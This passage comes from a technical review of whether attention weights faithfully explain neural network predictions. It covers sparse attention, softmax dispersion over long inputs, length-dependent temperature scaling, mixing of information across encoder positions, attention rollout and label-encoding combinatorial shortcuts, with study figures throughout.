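| Recurrent, 20News | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Recurrent, SST | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Transformer, 20News | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

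Sparsemax made the attention weights agree almost perfectly with the influence of hidden states in the recurrent models. Much of this agreement follows from the method, because a hidden state with zero weight also has zero gradient. Agreement with the influence of the input words fell in four of the six cases, barely changed in one and rose substantially in one. Agreement with leave-one-out scores rose in three cases and fell in three. Meister and colleagues emphasise a downward trend on IMDb as λ increases, but their results across all three datasets support the weaker conclusion that sparsity doesn't reliably make attention a better guide to the input.

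They also measured how widely influence was spread over the words and found that it stayed spread out even when the weights were sparse. They report correlations of −0.41 to −0.94 between λ and the entropy of the words' influence, and conclude that sparser attention disperses influence further. But a larger λ means sparser attention, so negative correlations imply that influence became more concentrated. Unless the signs are misprinted, this part of their argument is wrong.

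Meister and colleagues called their analysis preliminary and noted a contrary result in *The Explanation Game* (2020). That paper treated the words with non-zero weight as the explanation and found that sparse attention made explanations more useful by the paper's own measure. Both findings may hold, because an explanation's usefulness to a recipient can differ from its faithfulness to the model.

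### Newer tests of faithfulness in transformers

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test sparse attention by changing the input or the network. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continued training two language models, GPT-2 and the seven-billion-parameter OLMo. They gave every connection between two positions a gate that either lets the softmax weight through or sets it to zero. Training minimised the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a limit slightly above the original model's loss. GPT-2 kept 0.22 percent of its connections and OLMo kept 0.44 percent.

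The remaining weights no longer have to sum to one. In GPT-2, heads averaged less than one open connection per position, so a head can pass on nothing.

Draye and colleagues used activation patching to find out which parts of the models mattered. They ran each model on a prompt it answered correctly and on an altered version that led to a wrong answer, then swapped internal values between the two runs and measured how the preference for the right answer changed. When GPT-2 had to copy a letter from earlier in a sequence, 9 heads accounted for 90 percent of this preference in the sparse model, compared with 61 heads in the original. Across all tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

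This is better evidence than a tidy heat map, because interventions showed that the remaining connections produce the behaviour. But it describes the retrained model, and the original may compute the same answer differently. It also doesn't show that the largest weights fall on the most influential words, since the connected positions hold mixed information. Draye and colleagues themselves warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists the need to fine-tune a trained model as the method's main limitation.

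Comparisons without retraining give more modest results. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.39 between how unequally attention heads distribute their weight and their insertion-minus-deletion scores. Explanations built from the most concentrated heads scored better than those built from all heads, and those built from the least concentrated quarter scored worse. Concentration is therefore a useful but weak sign of which heads to use.

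*Sparse Token Routing in Efficient Transformers* (2026) removed the highest-scored words from 200 medical questions. The resulting drop was 0.328 for a model with sparse routing, which selects the words it processes, and 0.294 for ordinary last-layer attention in BERT, a standard transformer. The small difference may come from the models, because each method was applied to a different one. Ordinary attention also passed the study's faithfulness test, so on this task the weights carried information about influence even without sparsity.

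## Input length, noise and the strength of the relevant signal

Unlike sparsemax, softmax leaves every background segment some weight, and these small amounts add up in a long input. Suppose the foreground scores Δ points more than each of the other m − 1 segments, which all have the same score. Its softmax weight is then

α = e^Δ / (e^Δ + m − 1)

| Foreground's lead, Δ | 9 segments | 196 segments | 4,000 segments |
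|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.005 |
| 6.2 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.67 |

A lead of 3 points gives the foreground 0.72 of the weight in a mosaic of nine photographs, but only 0.09 among 196 patches, the number in the captioning network of Xu and colleagues. Keeping the weight at 0.72 with 196 patches requires a lead of about 6.2 points. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of competitors, by about 0.7 points each time that number doubles. But training on short inputs does little to push a focus model's lead beyond what those inputs require.

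### Small weights and wrong rankings

A foreground segment with 0.09 of the weight among 196 segments still has 20 times as much as any other segment, so it would count as a success under focus accuracy but not under SAIF. The drop in SAIF that Vashisht and Ramaswamy found between 5 and 20 segments may therefore partly reflect weight spreading out, as well as weight going to the wrong segment.

Whether the spread harms the answer depends on the background. If the background vectors are zero, the classification model can scale up what remains of the foreground. If they contain independent noise, much of it cancels in the average. The ratio of the foreground's contribution to the typical size of the combined background noise is then proportional to e^Δ/√(m − 1). With a lead of Δ = 3, going from m = 9 to m = 196 segments divides this ratio by 5, while the foreground's weight falls by a factor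 of almost 8. At 196 segments, the answer may still depend mostly on the foreground, although someone reading the weights would attribute 91 percent of it to the background.

Length can also change which segment ranks first. If each background segment independently has a 1 percent chance of outscoring the foreground, at least one does so in 8 percent of inputs with 9 segments and in 86 percent of inputs with 196. Sharpening the weights can't fix this, because it keeps the scores in the same order. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) makes the same distinction in terms of temperature, the number by which a model divides its scores before applying softmax. A temperature of zero removes the spread but can't correct wrong scores.

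### Why softmax spreads out

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that this spread, which they call dispersion, eventually affects every softmax attention head that covers the whole input. Their proof assumes a finite vocabulary, continuous layers and a temperature above zero. Under these conditions, all of a head's scores stay within a fixed range however long the input is. If the range has width δ and the temperature is T, every weight satisfies

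αᵢ ≤ exp(δ/T) / m

The numerator is constant, so each weight must approach zero as m grows. How soon this matters depends on δ. When Veličković and colleagues gave the language model Gemma 2B a code file of about 4,000 tokens, δ averaged 5.7 across its heads. At that length, a head with a δ of 5.7 can put at most about 7 percent of its weight on any one token. The largest δ was 14.8, which allows a head to put more than 99 percent on one token, so dispersion at this length affects some heads far more than others.

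They also trained a small model with one attention head to find the highest-priority item in a set and report which of ten classes it belonged to. Training sets had 5 to 16 items. Accuracy was 98.6 percent with 16 items, 53.8 percent with 1,024 and 12.4 percent with 16,384, close to the 10 percent expected from guessing. Dispersion may not be the only cause of this decline, because larger sets also made it harder to rank the right item first. The priorities were random numbers between 0 and 1, so the average gap between the top two was about 0.06 with 16 items and 0.00006 with 16,384.

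As a remedy, they lowered the temperature whenever the weights were spread out, without retraining the model. Accuracy rose only from 53.8 to 57.7 percent with 1,024 items, and from 12.4 to 14.0 percent with 16,384. They warned against setting the temperature to zero in a trained model, because the wrong item may have the highest score.

Dispersion must eventually cause errors even when attention ranks the items correctly. Veličković and colleagues considered a set with one high-valued item among many identical lower ones. Once the high item's weight is too small for the computer's number format to register, the classification model receives the same vector as if the item were absent. Until then, the model could in principle amplify the small difference the item makes.

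### Remedies that adjust to length

A more direct remedy is to multiply the scores by a number that grows with input length. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, first let a language model learn a separate multiplier for each input length up to 1,024 tokens. The learned values closely followed a logarithmic curve, so he set the multiplier to s · log m, where m is the input length and each head learns its own s. If one segment's score exceeds all others by more than 1/s, its weight then approaches 1 as the input grows. If all scores lie within 1/s of each other, every weight approaches zero.

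In the example above, suppose we choose s so that the multiplier is 1 for nine segments. With 196 segments, a lead of 3 then gives the foreground 0.87 of the weight instead of 0.09. Nakanishi's models predicted text better than the standard model at lengths up to about ten times those used in training.

Logarithmic growth suits only some sets of scores. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) derives it for tokens that are all about equally similar to one another. In that model, a multiplier that is too small makes each token average over all the others, and one that is too large makes each token attend only to itself. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes keys scattered at random on a sphere in d dimensions. The multiplier must then grow with length m as m^(2/(d−1)), which is proportional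 to length in three dimensions but grows very slowly in high dimensions. Bruno and colleagues attribute the difference between the two laws to the geometry of the competing scores, so a single rule is unlikely to suit every head.

A fixed temperature can also fail quickly as inputs get longer. In a card-table task in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, the best temperature for 8 cards failed from 48 cards onwards, while one that fell with the logarithm of the number of competing pairs worked at every size tried, up to 364 cards. *TabICLv2* (2026), which presents a model for tabular data, describes methods that compute the temperature adjustment from the input's content, either alone or together with its length.

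Other remedies change the softmax itself. Adding an irrelevant token always lowers the existing softmax weights. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that α-entmax, a family of functions that includes softmax and sparsemax, can avoid this by giving the new token zero weight. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to find the right document as the number of documents grows to dispersion. One of the remedies it studies adds a learned constant to the softmax denominator, so the weights can sum to less than one. The attention head can then give every token little weight when nothing matches.

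### How attention finds a weak signal

Barnfield and colleagues studied the classification of noisy inputs in which a few tokens of each positive input carry a signal. They calculated how strong that signal must be for attention to detect it in a long input. The largest of L noise values, one per token, is typically about √(2 log L), which is 3.2 for 196 tokens and 4.4 for 16,384. They proved that attention with the best possible parameters can classify perfectly, in the limit of long inputs, if the signal stays a fixed proportion above this level. A linear classifier that averages all tokens equally needs a signal well above √L divided by the number of tokens that carry it. If only one token carries the signal, that value is 14 for 196 tokens and 128 for 16,384.

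Training may not find a suitable set of parameters even if one exists, so Barnfield and colleagues also examined the first two steps of training. After the first step, attention was still uniform, but the classification weights had picked up a trace of the signal from the average, which gets weaker as inputs get longer. In the second step, this trace turned the query towards the signal. *Asymptotic Signal Subspace Recovery in Softmax Attention Models* (2026) describes how this process can reinforce itself, because a better aligned query puts more weight on informative tokens, which further improves the alignment.

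In some of the settings that Barnfield and colleagues studied, the query pointed away from the signal after the second step, so informative tokens tended to get less weight than noise. The query's direction depends on the class balance, signal strength and learning rates, among other things. They suggest choosing the learning rate for the classifier's constant term so that the query doesn't point away from the signal.

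### Attention on mislabelled examples

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, studied what attention learns when some training labels are wrong. In their model, every example has a relevant token, which contains the signal for the example's true class plus noise. A few other tokens contain a much weaker class signal, including one, the confusing token, whose signal is for the wrong class. The rest are pure noise.

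Sakamoto and Sato used a fixed classification model that could already tell the two class signals apart, and trained only the attention. The model can therefore fit a wrong label only by moving its attention to a token that suggests the wrong class. Whether it does so depends on the number of training examples, n, and the signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = (length of the signal vector) / (σ√d)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each of a token's d entries. The important quantity is n × SNR². Examples of the same class share a signal, so their updates reinforce one another, but each example has its own noise. When n × SNR² is large, the shared signal dominates training. When it is small, the model can identify individual examples by their noise and learn where to attend in each.

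Their simulations used 20 training examples, each with eight tokens and a 20 percent chance of a wrong label. The values of n × SNR² below follow from their settings.

| Signal length | d | n × SNR² | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Selected on mislabelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 200 | 0.80 | 1.00 | Relevant token |
| 20 | 2,000 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Confusing token |
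| 5 | 5,000 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.87 | Confusing token or pure noise |

With the strongest signal, attention selected the relevant token whether or not the label was right, so the model did not fit the wrong labels. With the intermediate signal, attention selected the relevant token on correctly labelled examples. On mislabelled ones, the theory predicts that attention first moves away from the relevant token and then settles on the confusing one. According to the theorem, this case occurs when n × SNR² is small. A value of 4 can count as small because the theorem describes how the quantities grow and sets no exact boundary.

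A model can thus generalise even though noise steers its attention on some training examples. A new example contains different noise, so what the model memorised has little effect on it. To generalise, the model needs a class signal strong enough for the relevant token to outscore random noise, and training must continue long after the model has fitted every training label. The extra time grows exponentially as n × SNR² shrinks. If the signal is much weaker, noise largely determines which token the model selects on new examples too.

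In the intermediate case, the weights on a mislabelled example correctly identify the token that produced the model's answer, but that token indicates the wrong class. An attention map from the training data can therefore be a poor guide to the same model's maps on new data.

The theory holds the number of tokens constant, so it does not cover dispersion. It also keeps the classification model fixed, which excludes the cases of Pandey and colleagues in which that part of the model adapts to a wrong focus. Sakamoto and Sato also used real data, retraining the last attention layer of pretrained image and text models with 10 percent of the labels wrong. As the training set grew from 20 to 1,000 examples, test accuracy rose from 88.5 to 91.4 percent on handwritten digits but fell from 83.6 to 77.6 percent on news topics. With 1,000 examples, the news model still fitted almost all of its training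 labels, although the theory predicts that more examples make memorisation harder.

### When several segments would each suffice

Real inputs often repeat their evidence, as when a review calls a film excellent three times. If the repeated segments have identical vectors, the attended input depends only on their total weight. Weights of 0.6 and 0.1 on two such segments give the same output as 0.1 and 0.6, so which one ranks first is arbitrary. The two patterns are equally good by both the label standard and the reliance standard.

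The total weight on the repeated segments is therefore more informative than the largest single weight. If k of m segments share the same lead Δ over the rest, their total is

k·e^Δ / (k·e^Δ + m − k)

With a lead of 3, ten relevant segments among 196 have a total weight of 0.52, or about 0.05 each. A single relevant segment would have a weight of 0.09. Repeating the relevant signal therefore makes the attention map look more diffuse, even though the relevant segments receive more of the total weight. If 5 percent of the segments are relevant at every length, their total weight stays at about 0.51 as the input gets longer, while the weight of each segment approaches zero.

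*Attention at Absolute Zero* gives an example with exact ties. Attention is used to find the shortest route between two towns by scoring the 47 towns that could lie between them. At a high temperature, it gives an average length of 7.4 roads, which no route has. At zero temperature, it gives the correct minimum of 6 roads and the five towns that lie on routes of that length. A method that had to select one town would find the same minimum but leave out the other four towns.

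Much of the theory excludes duplicated evidence by assumption. The proof by Wu and colleagues requires exactly one decisive token in each sequence, and the task of Duranthon and colleagues has only one relevant token. Barnfield and colleagues allow several tokens to carry the same signal but add independent noise to each, so the noise determines which of them ranks first. Chen and colleagues found that their logarithmic rule still holds with a fixed number of exact ties. In the model of Bruno and colleagues, a few of the closest keys share the weight in random proportions when the multiplier grows at the critical rate. Their result extends to weakly correlated tokens only if close matches do not come in clusters, and duplicated evidence produces such clusters.

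Repetition can also distort the balance between pieces of evidence. The ratio of two softmax weights depends only on their scores, so ten copies of a segment get ten times the total weight of a single segment with the same score, even if the copies add nothing new. *Rethinking Sequence Compression with Test-time Regression* (2026) proposes combining tokens so that each token's influence depends on the part of its content that cannot be predicted from the other tokens. Further copies then count for less and less. With ordinary softmax, a large total weight may mean only that the same evidence appears many times.

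## Encoders that mix information between positions

An encoder can create this kind of repetition from a single word. If "brilliant" appears once in a review, a recurrent encoder can carry the approval it expresses into the hidden states at many other positions. Attention is applied to these hidden states, so the weight on position i applies to a mixture of information from word i and other words, and the attention map doesn't show how much each word contributed.

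Mixing information between positions may make the hidden states so alike that it hardly matters how the model divides its attention weight among them. Even where the weight does matter, the state with the most weight may influence the output because of information it carries from a word elsewhere in the text.

### When the hidden states are nearly alike

Suppose every hidden state is a common vector c plus a small difference dᵢ that belongs to position i. Because the weights sum to one, the attended input is

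x̃ = α₁(c + d₁) + … + αₘ(c + dₘ) = c + (α₁d₁ + … + αₘdₘ)

The common part doesn't depend on the weights, so shuffling them changes only the part in brackets. If no difference is longer than δ, shuffling moves the attended input by at most 2δ. When δ is small compared with the length of c, all attention maps produce nearly the same attended input.

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, make the same point in terms of the classifier's output. If the classifier is linear, its score for the whole text is the weighted average of the scores it would give each position's state alone. Suppose the words in "the film was brilliant" have weights of 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.75. If their states score 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.0, the probability of a positive review is 0.95, and changing the weights can't move it by more than about 0.01. If the states score 0, 0, 0 and 4, the probability is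 again 0.95, but swapping the weights of "the" and "brilliant" lowers it to 0.55.

Tutek and Šnajder measured how close trained classifiers come to the first case. They took texts that a model had classified correctly, computed the probability it gave its answer when all the attention weight was on one position, and averaged that probability over positions. In a task with two classes, an average of 0.5 would mean that a typical position contains no information about the answer. The average was 0.89 for separating world news from business news, and 0.57 for separating acute from chronic anemia in hospital records. Shuffling the weights lowered F1 by 3.9 points on the news task and by 22.4 points on the anemia task.

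Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured the similarity of the states themselves. Their measure, conicity, is the average cosine between the hidden states and their mean, h̄:

conicity = [cos(h₁, h̄) + … + cos(hₘ, h̄)] / m

Conicity is 1 if all the states point in the same direction. For m states at right angles to one another, it is 1/√m rather than 0, because each state is part of the mean. For a sentence of 17 words, that is 0.24. In ordinary LSTMs, a common type of recurrent encoder, Mohankumar and colleagues found values between 0.43 and 0.77, whereas randomly directed vectors would have given 0.30 or less.

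They describe the states as lying in a narrow cone, but these cosines correspond to angles of roughly 40 to 65 degrees. If the differences are perpendicular to the common vector and cancel out over a long text, the IMDb conicity of 0.69 implies that dᵢ is about as long as c. The extreme case above is therefore only an approximation. Conicity also doesn't measure which differences the classification model uses, so Tutek and Šnajder's measure explains more directly why shuffling the weights changes so little.

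### Training the states to differ

Mohankumar and colleagues tried two ways to make the states less alike. Their orthogonal LSTM removes from each new state the component along the sum of the earlier states. Their diversity LSTM leaves the encoder unchanged and adds λ × conicity to the training loss, with λ between 0.1 and 0.5. They compared both with an ordinary LSTM and with a model that processes each word separately. The table shows accuracy in percent on six of their datasets.

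| Dataset | Conicity, ordinary → diversity | Ordinary LSTM | Diversity LSTM | Orthogonal LSTM | No mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST film reviews | 0.68 → 0.20 | 81.8 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 80.1 |
| IMDb film reviews | 0.69 → 0.08 | 89.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 | 88.3 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.50 → 0.05 | 93.7 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 87.9 |
| Diabetes | 0.61 → 0.08 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 87.1 | 85.4 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 0.56 → 0.12 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 76.5 | 75.4 |
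| CNN question answering | 0.45 → 0.06 | 63.1 | 58.2 | 54.3 | 37.4 |

On film reviews, the two modified LSTMs lost only one or two points of accuracy, but that was nearly all of the benefit of a recurrent encoder, since the model without mixing did about as well. Anyone who can accept that loss could use the simpler model, whose weights apply to single words. The diversity LSTM is more useful on the Amazon reviews, where it lost less than a point and stayed five points ahead of the model without mixing. On the CNN questions, mixing was essential, and making the states less similar considerably reduced accuracy.

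Shuffling the attention weights changed the outputs of both modified models much more than those of the ordinary LSTM. On most datasets, removing fewer of the highest-weighted hidden states was also enough to change the modified models' decisions. Paraphrase detection was an exception, which Mohankumar and colleagues attributed to the need to read the whole sentence.

These tests remove or reweight hidden states, so they can't show which words the states depend on. Low conicity can't show this either, because the state at "and" can contain the meaning of "brilliant" and still point in a different direction from the other states.

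In another experiment, they looked at the words more directly. They trained a selector to find a small set of words from which each model could still predict the label, then measured how much attention weight fell on those words. On SST, the share rose from 35 percent with the ordinary LSTM to 62 percent with the diversity LSTM, even though the selected words made up less of the text. On the Amazon reviews, it rose only from 35 to 40 percent, while the selection grew from 16 to 24 percent of the text, so the weight per selected word fell.

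The Pearson correlation between attention weights and gradient scores also rose, from an average of 0.54 to 0.76 across all 14 tasks. It rose from 0.80 to 0.89 on IMDb and from 0.16 to 0.70 on a question-answering task that requires two supporting sentences, but it fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on SNLI. The choice of measure strongly affects these figures. Jain and Wallace's tau for film reviews was only 0.37 with a similar model, but Pearson correlation depends mostly on the few largest values.

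Fifteen computer science graduates compared heat maps from the ordinary and diversity LSTMs for 200 examples from each of four datasets. By majority vote, they preferred the diversity LSTM's map as an explanation in 72 percent of the Yelp reviews, 62 percent of the SNLI pairs, 88 percent of the paraphrase questions and 99 percent of the simplest question-answering examples. These ratings measure plausibility. On SNLI, the graduates preferred the diversity LSTM's maps even though they agreed less with gradients than the ordinary LSTM's maps did.

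### Tying each state to its own word

Tutek and Šnajder started from the observation that a classifier has no reason to keep each word's information at that word's position. Only the label counts towards the loss, so the encoder can overwrite a neutral word with the sentiment of the whole sentence. They tried four ways to keep the word and its hidden state together:

- Appending the word's input vector to the hidden state.
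- Adding the word's input vector to the hidden state (a residual connection).
- Tying, which adds a penalty to the loss proportional to the average squared distance between each hidden state hₜ and its word's input vector eₜ.
- Masked-word training, in which the encoder must also guess randomly hidden words from their context.

Each cell below gives F1 with the trained weights, followed by the points lost when the weights are shuffled. All figures are averages over five runs with additive attention.

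| Dataset | Ordinary | Word appended | Tying | Masked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 / 5.0 | 83.7 / 4.7 | 83.5 / 18.0 | 82.8 / 15.6 |
| World or business news | 95.9 / 3.9 | 95.9 / 2.6 | 95.0 / 14.6 | 95.2 / 6.6 |
| Baseball or hockey | 90.9 / 14.1 | 91.3 / 28.2 | 91.4 / 43.2 | 91.5 / 66.0 |
| IMDb | 88.3 / 13.4 | 88.3 / 14.0 | 87.1 / 43.3 | 87.5 / 26.5 |
| Anemia | 92.4 / 22.4 | 92.8 / 22.2 | 91.3 / 27.6 | 89.7 / 37.7 |

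Tying made the models more sensitive to their weights on all five datasets, and it did so again when Tutek and Šnajder repeated the experiment with dot-product attention. Tying lowered F1 by at most 1.7 points. Masked-word training was less reliable. With dot-product attention, it made the SST and IMDb models slightly less sensitive to shuffling than the ordinary models.

Appending the word had little effect outside the baseball and hockey posts, and Tutek and Šnajder report that adding it worked about as well as appending it. Yet adding the word more than doubled their estimate of how much information a hidden state holds about its own word, from 2.3 to 5.1 on SST, slightly more than tying did (4.9). Keeping information about a word at its position is therefore not enough. The state must also hold less information about the label from the rest of the text, and a model that only adds the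 word back can still use that information.

A large drop in performance shows that the output depends on the attention weights, but its size is a poor measure of how much information they carry. With uniform weights, the tied IMDb model had an F1 of 31, well below the 50 or so that random guessing would give on balanced data. The model was probably assigning nearly every review to one class because changing the weights had moved the scores to one side of the decision threshold.

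### Training on disturbed attention scores

Kitada and Iyatomi (2021), in *Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training*, changed the attention scores instead of the hidden states. At each training step, their method approximates the small disturbance r to the scores that would change the predicted probabilities most. It then adds a penalty for that change:

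loss = usual loss + λ KL(p with scores a ‖ p with scores a + r)

The penalty needs no labels, so the model can also train on unlabelled text. A variant builds the disturbance from the differences between the words' scores, which should encourage clearer contrasts. On IMDb, this variant raised F1 from 88.8 to 92.6 and the correlation between attention and gradients from 0.79 to 0.88. Its attention also agreed better with the words people had marked as evidence, though the agreement remained modest.

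The method requires extra computation at every step, and these results used 150,000 unlabelled sentences that the ordinary model was not trained on. Much of the gain on IMDb seems to come from the extra data and the general training method, since applying the same kind of disturbance to the word vectors, with the same unlabelled text, gave an F1 of 92.3 and a correlation of 0.86. But on SST, disturbing the word vectors lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.78, while disturbing the attention scores raised it to 0.90.

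Kitada and Iyatomi trained their models to keep the same output when the attention scores change, whereas Tutek and Šnajder counted a large change in output as progress. A model could meet both aims by ignoring small disturbances and still responding to a complete shuffle, but Kitada and Iyatomi's results don't show that their models do both.

### What agreement with gradients shows

Reducing the mixing should raise the agreement between attention and gradients because, when the attention weights are held fixed, the gradient for word i sums the word's effects through every hidden state that contains information about it. Without mixing, only state i contains that information, so some agreement is built in, as with Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder. Higher agreement is therefore good evidence that a weight refers to the word at its own position, but weak evidence that the word contributed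 to the answer.

In the photograph with the reversed scores, the sky patch has the most attention weight but contributes nothing to the output, because its first number, the one the classification model uses, is zero. With the weights held fixed, the lengths of the three patches' gradients are still exactly proportional to their attention weights, so the correlation is 1. The gradient correctly shows that changing the sky's first number would affect the output, even though that number contributes nothing in this photograph.

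Stronger evidence would come from removing words from the input in order of their attention weight and rerunning the whole encoder. None of these three studies did this in its main experiments. Mohankumar and colleagues came closest, using a selector to test whether a small set of words was enough for the prediction.

### Mixing in transformers

More layers give an encoder more opportunities to mix information between positions. In a preliminary experiment by Tutek and Šnajder, shuffling the attention weights lowered the ordinary IMDb model's F1 by 13.4 points with one LSTM layer but by 1.4 with three. For the ordinary news model, the drop shrank from 3.9 points to 0.1. Tying still helped with three layers, but the drop for the tied IMDb model shrank from 43.3 points to 21.3.

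Transformers usually have several layers. Their residual connections help preserve each token but, like Tutek and Šnajder's residual baseline, don't remove the information shared between positions. Tutek and Šnajder also cite a 2019 study by Voita, Sennrich and Titov, which found that transformers lose more information about the input token in deeper layers. Models trained to restore masked words, however, had more of that information in their top layers. How much of a token's identity survives therefore depends on the training task as well as the architecture.

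Eggen and colleagues observed a related pattern in an image transformer. They measured how sensitive the output was to changes in each patch's vector along a direction that represents a concept, such as stripes for a zebra. In early layers, this sensitivity varied widely between patches, while the classification token attended to them almost evenly. In deeper layers, the sensitivity became more uniform and the attention more concentrated. They suggest that self-attention had spread information about the concept to patches that don't show it. If so, the attention map is most concentrated in the layers where the vector at each position holds the least information about its own patch.

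### Attention rollout and its assumptions

Attention rollout tries to trace the weights in later layers back to the input. For each layer l, it averages the attention matrices of all heads into one matrix, A⁽ˡ⁾, and gives the residual connection an equal share by averaging that matrix with the identity matrix, I. It then multiplies the results through the layers:

R⁽ˡ⁾ = (0.5 A⁽ˡ⁾ + 0.5 I) R⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾, starting from R⁽⁰⁾ = I

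Suppose that in the first of two layers, the position of "and" puts 0.8 of its weight on "brilliant" and 0.2 on itself, while every other position attends only to itself. In the second layer, the classification token puts 0.9 of its weight on "and", 0.1 on itself, and none on "brilliant". Rollout also counts the path from "brilliant" through "and", so it gives "brilliant" 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18, "and" 0.27, and the classification token the remaining 0.55.

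Rollout still assumes that attention weights measure how much information moves. It ignores the size and content of the vectors that the weights multiply, so "and" still gets 0.27 even if everything useful at that position came from "brilliant". Rollout also assumes an equal share for the residual connection, which gives the direct path through twelve layers a factor of 0.5¹², or about 0.0002. With a residual share of 0.9, the factor would be 0.28. Like the raw weights, rollout gives the same map for every class.

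Recent tests on images give it mixed support. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, trained four networks to recognise defect patterns on semiconductor wafers. Their deletion test zeroed the highest-ranked pixels first, so a lower score is better. Rollout on a standard vision transformer scored 0.211, while Grad-CAM on the three other networks scored between 0.432 and 0.525. This comparison changes both the network and the explanation method, and the transformer was also a weaker classifier.

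RISE, a method that needs no access to the network's internal values, scored about 0.1 on all four networks. It ran each image under 4,000 random masks and recorded which visible regions coincided with high confidence. Rollout takes far less computation because it needs only the attention weights from a single run, but it identified the influential pixels less well on this test. RISE has some advantage in a deletion test because it also works by hiding parts of the image. When Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead of setting them to zero, the order of the networks reversed, so these scores don't establish a general ranking.

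Eggen and colleagues compared raw attention with other methods, including SHAP, on fine-tuned BERT text classifiers. They masked the words each method ranked highest and measured comprehensiveness, where higher is better. Their attention score averages the weights from the classification token to each word over all layers and heads. SHAP estimates each word's contribution from predictions on many partly masked versions of the text.

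| Ranking | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| Attention × positive gradient | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

Raw attention was clearly better than chance on all three datasets, but clearly worse than the same weights multiplied by their gradients. Poolpol and colleagues found the same order on breast scans. Adding gradients takes one backward pass and no retraining, so it needs less compute than any of the changes to recurrent encoders. It also explains the original model, whereas a diversity-trained or tied encoder is a new model that may reach its answers differently.

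Some researchers intervene inside the network instead. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) argue that attention maps can suggest hypotheses but that only interventions can show which heads drive the output. The usual method replaces a head's output with zeros, or with its average over a dataset, and measures how much performance drops. They cite a 2019 study by Michel and colleagues in which most of BERT's 144 heads made little difference when removed. But if two heads do the same job, removing either one may change nothing. The method also tests the importance of heads rather than words. If an essential head puts most of its weight on "and", a researcher would still have to change the input words to find out whether the information at that position came from "brilliant".

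## High attention weight on uninformative tokens

Trained models often put much of their attention weight on commas, full stops, separators between texts and other tokens with no obvious bearing on the answer. Mixing in the encoder partly explains this, because a comma's hidden state can hold information from other words. But a token can also attract weight when its vector contains nothing from the rest of the text. In a combinatorial shortcut, the model encodes the label for later layers in which of these tokens gets the weight. In an attention sink, a token gets a large weight but adds almost nothing to the output.

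### Weights that encode the label

*Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2021) argues that one root cause of misleading attention is the combinatorial shortcut. Later layers receive the product of weights and vectors, so they can draw information from either. Suppose every film review contains the extra tokens "A" and "B", whose vectors are fixed and different. If the model puts its weight on "A" in positive reviews and on "B" in negative ones, any classifier that can tell the two vectors apart can recover the label. The sentiment reaches the classifier through the weights, which the model computes from a query that summarises the whole review. Selectors that encode the label in their choice of words degenerate in the same way, but attention uses soft weights.

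Bai and colleagues explain the problem in terms of randomised experiments. For an input x with label y, they define the ideal set of weights m* as

m* = the m that minimises L(E[Y | x ⊙ m], y)

Here x ⊙ m is the input multiplied by the weights, E[Y | x ⊙ m] is the expected label given that weighted input, and L is the loss. The definition requires an unbiased estimate of the expected label. Later layers could learn one if training combined inputs and weights at random, as a clinical trial does with patients and treatments. In ordinary training, however, the weights depend on the input, so later layers receive only selected combinations.

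Their analogy is a study of uranium miners. Miners are usually stronger than average, so finding that they live as long as other people would not show that mining is harmless. Similarly, if "A" gets a high weight only in positive reviews, later layers learn to treat it as a sign of a positive review, although it appears in every review. Training then pushes the attention layer to put even more weight on "A" in positive reviews, and that weight comes to signal the class to the later layers.

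Bai and colleagues trained classifiers on IMDb film reviews and added four default tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", to every review. The query had access to the whole review, but the model could put weight only on the first five tokens and the default tokens. Equal weights would have given the default tokens 44 percent. When later layers received only the weighted sum (sum pooling), the default tokens took 68.3 percent of the weight on positive reviews and 93.5 percent on negative ones. Nearly all of the 68.3 percent was on "A". On negative reviews, "A" got 0.1 percent, and the other three default tokens shared the rest of the 93.5 percent.

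The pattern was similar across ten runs. Bai and colleagues suggest that this is because the pretrained word vector for "A" happens to be slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", while the other three are closer to "bad". These small chance differences apparently determined which class each token came to represent.

The experiment shows that shortcuts occur, but not how common they are. The first five tokens of a review often reveal little about its sentiment, so the design left the model few other ways to pass on the query's contents. In a model that can put weight on every word, words such as "brilliant" and "dull" would compete with the default tokens for that weight.

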